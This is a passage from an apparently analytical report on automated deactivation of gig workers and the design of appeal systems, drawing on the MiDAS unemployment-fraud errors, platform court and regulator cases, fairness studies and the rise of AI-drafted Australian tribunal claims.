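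Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the results for cases that the software had decided alone. The agency's own figures cover cases with some staff involvement that it had reviewed by May 2017:

| Who made the original decision | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
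| Software with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |

The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, but their involvement may not have caused the whole difference. The agency did not assign cases at random, so staff may have handled stronger ones. Even with staff involved, the review rejected nearly half of the findings.

The main reason for these reversals was a rule that both the software and the staff had applied. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, a method the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. The average is $500 for every week, so she appears to have been working while she claimed. A conscientious employee who trusted the average would have reached the same wrong conclusion as the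 software.

All other reasons together led to reversals in only about 13% of the reviewed cases. (A reversal did not always prove innocence, either. If an employer would not supply weekly figures, the agency dropped the finding.)

Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information. Northern Express describes a woman named Martin, whose employer paid her every two weeks for a part-time job. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, but her employer reported what she had earned each week. MiDAS treated the mismatch as fraud, though a phone call might have settled the matter. Clearing her name took a year and a half, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

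Michigan also reviewed the cases of people who had never appealed, which no platform is known to have done. It reversed about 44,000 of more than 62,000 such cases, or 70%, and refunded $20.8 million (WKAR, 2017). When people did appeal, the state auditor found, the appeal confirmed the software's accusation only 8% of the time (Associated Press, 2017). In Michigan, then, not appealing was very weak evidence that an accusation was correct. Platforms' error rates may be far lower, but the result is a reason not to assume that couriers who don't appeal are guilty.

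From August 2015, only trained staff could make fraud findings. This ended fully automated accusations, but the mistakes may have continued. In 2021, a lawyer told Bridge Michigan that he still received daily calls about problems like the earlier ones, though his account does not show how common they were.

### Checking a fact and judging a prediction

The face-matching results apply fairly directly to platforms, since a reviewer who compares two photos does the same task as the participants. The main uncertainty is whether platforms' reviewers are better selected and trained than the volunteers in the experiments. Michigan's experience with wage averages also applies. If phone location is unreliable among tower blocks, a reviewer who sees only Danuta's location log will repeat the software's mistake.

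Much of Green's evidence applies less well to account disputes, because it concerns predictions. A judge cannot look up whether a defendant will reoffend. An account dispute is usually about something that has already happened, such as whether a courier delivered a meal or lent out her login. The reviewer can call the restaurant, ask for a new selfie or read the customer's messages. If this gives her evidence the software never had, she can correct its mistakes without being better at interpreting the same data.

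But a reviewer can use this advantage only if she has the time and permission to look. The Uber reviewers in Australia who had to disregard Ayyub's explanation could not do so, and in Amsterdam Uber could not show that its reviewers had.

### Feeling fairly treated and getting the right result

People may value a human reviewer for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that people prefer human reviewers because they seem easier to influence. In an online study, this preference was stronger among people with a greater desire for control over their lives. A reviewer who is open to persuasion may well listen to an innocent courier, but can also be persuaded by a skilful account renter.

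A right to appeal seems to matter more to people than having a human involved in the original decision. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to judge a bank that had refused a loan to a fictional customer. They varied whether the bank explained the refusal, whether a person oversaw the software, and whether the customer could contest the result.

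The right to contest made the procedure seem fairer, accounting for about 14% of the variation in people's ratings after allowing for the other factors. Explanations had a similar effect on whether people thought the bank had informed Kim fairly (22%). Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair the procedure seemed, and the data were about seven times as likely if oversight made no difference as if it made one.

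Participants did not think Kim had much of a say, even with an appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's say at −1.84 on average without an appeal, and at −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on its form. They were judging a stranger's loan on paper, so couriers who have lost their income may see things differently.

Neither study measured whether appeals produced correct results, and a platform could improve couriers' experience of appeals without improving accuracy, or the reverse. Suppose a platform has deactivated 100 couriers, 30 of them wrongly. If it phones all 100 politely and then confirms every decision, they may feel better treated, but 30 are still wrongly out of work. If it instead finds a faulty location rule and reopens 25 of the 30 accounts without speaking to anyone, the results are far more accurate, but the couriers may find the process as baffling as before. In a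 satisfaction survey, couriers could easily rate the appeal with the phone calls higher.

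## What an appeal system needs: requirements drawn from the cases

A reviewer can correct a mistake only if the facts reach her in time and the platform acts on her answer. The best-documented disputes went wrong at several different points:

| Case | Trigger | Who decided | What the worker learned | Who reviewed it | Time taken | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manjang, Britain | Four flagged logins and one failed photo check | An automatic rule, on Uber's last account | Account sharing, then "mismatches" | Support staff without the records | 4½ months to reopen, almost 3 years to settle | Account back, undisclosed settlement |
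| Three Uber drivers, Amsterdam | Fraud alerts | Software, with a review Uber could not substantiate | Fraud, without particulars | Court of appeal | About 2½ years to the ruling | A right to an explanation, which two of them then had to enforce |
| Uber drivers, French complaint | Suspected fraud or low ratings | Software, according to the regulator | Too little to challenge it | Dutch regulator | About 6 years to the fine | Fine under appeal, nothing for drivers |
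| Deliveroo riders, Bologna | Missed or late-cancelled sessions | Software | Their booking time, but not the formula | Court, at the unions' request | 1 year | Damages for the unions, nothing for riders |
| Foodinho riders, Italy | Low scores, expired documents, failed face checks | Mostly software | A standard message | Italian regulator | About 2 years | Fine and orders to change the system |
| Ride-hailing drivers, Seattle | Complaints, background checks, expired documents | The platform | Varied | The platform again, with a union arguing the case | Median of 111 days | Account back, sometimes lost pay |
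| Ayyub, Australia | Rating below 85% | Software, then reviewers limited to five points | The threshold, but not how Uber applied it | Fair Work Commission | 276 days | Account back, lost pay |
| Khan, Australia | Two customer complaints | Uber, after a phone call | A date and little else | Fair Work Commission | 167 days | Account back, lost pay |

Humans took part in several of these decisions, but they often lacked the evidence or were not allowed to use it, and workers could not tell what they had to respond to. The table overrepresents long disputes because nobody writes a judgment about a mistake that a platform fixes with one phone call. These cases therefore can't show how well internal appeals usually work.

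An internal appeal is free for the worker and can reopen an account the same day, but the company is reviewing its own decision. External appeals took months or years, but they could force a platform to produce evidence, and some could award lost pay. The threat of an external appeal can speed up the internal one, as when Uber reopened Mohammad Hotak's account in Adelaide just before it had to answer his claim.

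Individual challenges mostly got people their accounts back, while collective ones led to fines or to a rule being condemned without compensation for the workers it had harmed. But one person's case can also affect a rule. Ayyub sought only his own account and pay, but the ruling made it harder for Uber to apply its 85% threshold to anyone else in the same way.

The failures in these cases point to eleven requirements, from the announcement of a threshold to the publication of error rates.

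### Known thresholds and a second way to prove identity

A platform should announce a threshold, and explain how it calculates the result, before the threshold counts against anyone. Uber Eats judged Ayyub partly on ratings he received before he had heard of the 85% rule. Kumar and Narayanan propose an in-app log that keeps every version of a policy and highlights what changed and for whom.

Workers may game a threshold they know. For ratings this is mostly harmless, since a courier who takes more care to stay above 85% is doing what the platform wants. Gaming is a real concern for fraud detection, so the platform can keep that threshold secret if it announces what conduct it treats as fraud.

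A worker who fails a face check also needs a way to prove her identity without relying on the same software and old photo. Manjang asked for a person to look at his pictures, and the agent who answered could not see them. Selfie checks can wrongly penalise workers and can also miss account sharing. One Indian worker told Kumar and Narayanan that a check had penalised him for not wearing the company T-shirt when he had it on. Another said a friend sometimes worked on his account and the check didn't detect this.

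A video call or a visit to an office with an identity document would be enough to confirm a worker's identity. The account holder could hand the phone to someone renting the account after the call, just as he can after a selfie. The platform can ask for the call at short notice during a shift, and should also take a new reference photo so that the worker doesn't fail again the following week.

### Reasons and evidence the worker can answer

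The platform should tell the worker what they are accused of and show them the evidence. Uber gave Khan only a date, so he may have defended himself over the wrong delivery.

Kumar and Narayanan have designed a screen for this, the Deactivation Card. Their mock-up shows a worker the notice of a 72-hour suspension for fraud, the policy clause, and the selfie that failed to match, with the order number and the time. A button starts the appeal, which requires a new selfie, an identity document and an explanation. The worker can then see who is handling the case and when that person will decide. Under this design, the platform could not send a deactivation notice unless the evidence and the appeal button were on the same screen.

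The time limits in the mock-up are less convincing. A worker has only 48 hours to appeal, which is short for someone who is ill or needs a translator. The appeal takes 24 to 72 hours, so the suspension could end before the decision arrives. The card also describes earnings as "unaffected", which can be true only of money the worker has already made.

A customer's complaint is harder to show to the worker than a selfie. The platform can withhold the customer's name. If the alleged conduct alone would identify somebody in danger, the platform could show the full complaint to the worker's representative, on condition that the representative does not share the identifying details. This is second best, because the representative could not ask the worker about those details. Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold information, because an innocent worker mainly needs the facts of her own case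 rather than the formula.

Sometimes a worker also needs to know which fact affected the decision. Huang and Grote suggest letting people query a model a limited number of times, choosing which inputs to change. Danuta, the invented courier, could ask whether the software would still have flagged her without the location reading taken among the tower blocks. If not, she would know which record to dispute.

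Fraudsters could use such queries to find the threshold. If each answer is only "flagged" or "not flagged", seven well-chosen questions can identify the threshold among 100 possible values, because each answer halves the range. A platform could reduce this risk by allowing only two or three questions, all about facts already in the worker's record.

### No loss of income before a review, except for stated dangers

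A worker should keep earning until somebody has examined the case, unless the suspicion concerns a danger the platform has listed beforehand. The list might include violence, threats, sexual misconduct, dangerous driving and signs that an unvetted person is carrying passengers. Uber's automatic suspensions over detours and abandoned trips, which the Dutch regulator found unlawful, would mostly fall outside it. If a platform wants to suspend workers in other cases, it could pay their average earnings in the meantime, as employers often do when they investigate an employee.

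Slow reviews cost workers money. In an invented example, a platform suspends 10,000 accounts a month, and 34% of the suspensions are wrong, the same share as in the earlier face-check example. Each suspended worker loses €100 a day while waiting for a review.

| Time to resolve a case | Wrongly suspended workers | Their combined loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| Five days | 3,400 | €1.7 million |
| One day | 3,400 | €340,000 |

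Suppose a reviewer costs the platform €30 an hour and needs half an hour per case. Reviewing all 10,000 cases costs €150,000 a month in reviewers' time, whether each review happens on the first day or the fifth. The only extra cost of faster reviews is spare staff for busy days. But workers bear the loss from delay, so the platform has little financial reason to hurry unless it owes them the pay they lost.

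The other 6,600 suspensions were justified. If the platform waits a day for a review before suspending anyone, these people get another day's work. That is tolerable if they pad their fares, but not if they are unvetted drivers carrying passengers. Exceptions to the wait should therefore depend on how serious the danger is, not just on the software's confidence score.

### A reviewer free to weigh any relevant fact, and a deadline

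The reviewer should be able to consider anything relevant to the case. Uber's five fixed criteria kept its reviewers from considering Ayyub's problems with parking. Platforms can reasonably reply that fixed criteria treat similar cases alike, and that a skilful liar can more easily persuade a reviewer who has more discretion. Platforms could keep the criteria as a starting point, let reviewers depart from them with a written reason, and have a second person reread a sample of decisions. Reviewers should also have to give a reason for confirming a suspension, because people correct fewer mistakes when corrections take extra effort.

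Deadlines should run from the worker's request and be short where the question is simple. One working day is enough to compare two faces or call a restaurant, while a disputed assault may need the two weeks that the EU directive allows. Uber took five weeks to tell Ayyub of a decision it had already made. If the platform misses the deadline, the account should reopen automatically, except in the listed cases of danger, where the platform should start paying the worker instead.

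A tight deadline may encourage reviewers to approve whatever the software proposes. It also gives workers a reason to delay answering the platform's questions if the account reopens when the deadline passes. The platform can pause the deadline while it waits for the worker's documents. Regular checks of finished cases would show whether reviewers are approving the software's proposals too readily.

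### Representation and an external appeal

Workers need someone to argue for them. The tribunal had accepted an 85% threshold in two cases where the worker had no union or barrister. Ayyub had both and successfully challenged the threshold, though representation may not explain the whole difference.

According to Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, the drivers' union in Washington State takes cases by phone, email or web form, or in person at its office. Its representatives then interview the driver for up to an hour. Public money and a dedicated fund pay part of the cost.

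Free representation may attract hopeless appeals, but a representative can turn them away or explain to the driver why the platform was right. The Washington union counts such an explanation as a success. A driver is more likely to believe it from a union than from the company that closed the account.

If the internal appeal fails, a body independent of the platform should be able to examine the facts and reopen the account. In Chicago, Uber's reviewers accepted some drivers' genuine documents only after a television station sent them in. The external appeal should cover accusations of fraud and assault, which do the most harm when they are false. Uber's agreement in Washington excludes these accusations.

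Platforms fear long and expensive hearings, but most cases need no hearing if the platform has to hand over its file. One organiser of the Washington system described the aim as "a night court" that moves people through quickly. A frightened passenger may refuse to testify, so in assault cases the panel could question the passenger in private and ask the driver's questions on the driver's behalf.

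### Lost pay and correction of the system

A worker who wins should receive the pay she lost, even if the platform reopens the account voluntarily. Otherwise the platform can end the case cheaply by reopening the account once somebody complains, as Uber tried to do with Hotak.

Nobody knows exactly what a self-employed courier would have earned if she had not been deactivated, and she may have made up some of the loss on another app. A fixed formula avoids most of the argument over the amount. Because the rules in Washington specify a 12-week average, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues could build the calculation into their software. They also wonder whether the rules might have required platforms to disclose earnings if designers had helped write the rules. Attaching the last 12 weeks' earnings to every deactivation notice would cost a platform almost nothing, and the union would no longer need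 to photograph drivers' phones.

The platform should also correct the worker's file and look for other workers with the same problem. One uncorrected photo check later contributed to Manjang's lockout, and Michigan's unemployment agency repeated one faulty wage calculation in thousands of fraud cases. When several successful appeals have the same cause, the platform should reopen similar cases without waiting for each worker to object.

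Reopening old cases takes time and may let some cheats back in, so the platform could start with a sample. Suppose it randomly picks 50 of 2,000 deactivations that relied on phone location among tower blocks. If it finds 20 mistakes, the rest probably include several hundred more. If it finds none, it has a good reason to stop.

### Published error and overturn rates

Platforms should publish how many people they suspend and deactivate, how many appeal, how many win, and how long appeals take. They should report these figures separately for face checks, fraud flags, ratings and complaints, and break them down by group of workers. Without these figures, nobody can tell whether the 80% success rate of represented drivers in Seattle reflects careless deactivations or a few strong cases.

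A platform could improve its published overturn rate simply by rejecting more appeals. An outside auditor should therefore re-examine a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody contested. If 10% of 400 randomly chosen deactivations are wrong, the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. Estimating the rate for each group of workers with similar precision requires a sample of about that size from each group.

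A fraudster or competitor could make little use of such totals. Privacy is a stronger objection, because a platform may not know its workers' ethnicity and the law may restrict it from asking. An independent researcher could ask a sample of workers to volunteer that information and publish only the totals.

### AI on both sides of an appeal

Software is already taking over parts of the appeal. Indian platforms sharply cut their local staff after the Covid pandemic and left chatbots as the main channel for complaints, according to Kumar and Narayanan's interviewees. Workers could previously approach a company representative in their area, and staff often visited them. Chat support still helps with urgent problems during a delivery, such as a customer who does not answer. But one worker said a platform's chatbot "only responds based on the data fed into it", which is a serious limitation if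 that data caused the lockout.

Workers are using AI too, and the best evidence comes from Australia's Fair Work Commission. Applications of all kinds to the commission rose from about 30,000 a year to 40,190 and then 44,075, according to Dynamic Business. The commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) reports another 44,039 in the ten months to the end of April 2026, a pace of about 53,000 a year.

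The tribunal's president, Adam Hatcher, attributes most of the growth to generative AI. He argues in *President's statement* (Hatcher, 2026) that dismissal claims followed the state of the labour market until about the time popular AI tools appeared. The tribunal also finds AI-generated language in many applications.

Researchers working for the Commission surveyed 408 applicants and 211 respondents and held 18 interviews, according to HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases*. About 40% of the applicants said they had used AI. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports that the Commission's members put the share closer to 50%.

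Hatcher's explanation is plausible, but the survey alone does not establish it. If 40% of 53,000 applicants used AI, that is about 21,000 people, while annual applications have grown by about 23,000. AI would explain most of that growth only if more than half of those 21,000 people would not have applied without it. This estimate is rough because the survey covered only dismissal-related claims, and some applicants may have hidden their use of AI or only asked a chatbot whether to apply.

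The pattern of claims supports him. Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026) reports that the research found AI steers people who are not eligible to claim unfair dismissal towards "general protections" claims, which allege that an employer punished somebody for exercising a right. Those claims have grown faster than unfair dismissal claims. HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent* finds that unfair dismissal claims are up 41% on the three-year average, general protections claims over dismissal are up 62%, and similar disputes without a dismissal are up 135%.

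The extra claims are not necessarily weaker. The research also found that AI helps people who would previously have given up before applying, and some of them will have had valid claims. Many drivers who lose their accounts do not speak the tribunal's language well, and the Fair Work Commission's draft *Guidance note on the use of Gen AI* (2026) acknowledges that AI can help people without a lawyer express themselves more clearly. To find out whether the extra claims are weaker, the tribunal would have to compare how often applicants succeed with and without AI.

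Results vary widely for people who use AI to argue their own cases. An academic named Baker won a dispute with his university in August 2026 without a lawyer. He used several paid AI agents to assemble his case, follow up references and anticipate the university's arguments, according to Monash Lens' *An ‘AI legal team’ has won its first case*. In the same month, a supermarket worker conceded at his hearing that he had not worked long enough to claim unfair dismissal. He had kept sending AI-drafted submissions after a clear warning, and the tribunal ordered him to pay costs, HRD's *Worker must pay ALDI's costs after running dismissal claim on AI* reports. The cases he cited were real, so checking for invented citations would not have helped him.

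The growth makes external appeals slower for everyone. The Commission must cut its budget by about 11% while handling this workload, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026). The pressure is affecting its ability to decide cases on time, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. The nearly 400 deactivation claims in 2025 make up less than 1% of the total, so couriers and drivers have added little to the queue, but they have to wait in it without an income.

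The tribunal is itself developing an AI tool that checks workplace agreements for problems before a member decides on them, and is considering an AI voice agent to answer its helpline. It rules out generative AI for decisions under the Fair Work Acts, according to APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission*.

### What a person must still decide

Good writing is no longer much evidence of a good case when both sides can produce a fluent statement in minutes. Dynamic Business describes how Hatcher tested this by giving ChatGPT a few facts about an imaginary dismissal. In under ten minutes, it produced an application and a witness statement with a largely invented story. A platform could generate an equally convincing summary of a courier's supposed fraud. Reviewers will have to rely more on original records, such as the selfie, the location log and the customer's messages, and on what people can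 confirm from their own knowledge.

Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for the Australian tribunal has had to disclose it and check that the facts and sources are real. Witnesses must also confirm that a statement reflects their own knowledge and words. These rules apply to both companies and workers, but only in the tribunal. In internal appeals, platforms should likewise disclose when AI has written the reasons and name an employee who has checked them against the evidence.

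Software can do much of the remaining work. It can translate the worker's reply, flag missing records and calculate lost pay. It could also reopen an account automatically when a new selfie clearly matches. If that is a mistake, the platform can suspend the account again, but an innocent worker cannot get lost days back. The EU directive requires a person to make decisions that restrict or end access, so it probably allows automatic decisions in the worker's favour.

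A person should decide whom to believe when a driver and a passenger describe the same ride differently, and whether an unforeseen circumstance excuses a low rating. Software can apply an 85% threshold, but a person has to judge whether that is fair to a courier who delivers mainly to apartment buildings with nowhere to park. That person also has to be able to explain the decision afterwards. In Sajid Warraich's case in Australia, the witness Uber sent was not the person who had made the decision.

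The reviewer should read the worker's own reply, or speak to her, rather than rely on an AI summary. If the summary leaves out the parking problem, the reviewer won't consider it, which is the same result as under Uber's rule that reviewers had to ignore it. Limiting replies to one page, plus the evidence, would keep the reading to a few minutes per case. Without a limit, platforms may object that AI lets workers send 20 pages where they used to send one paragraph.
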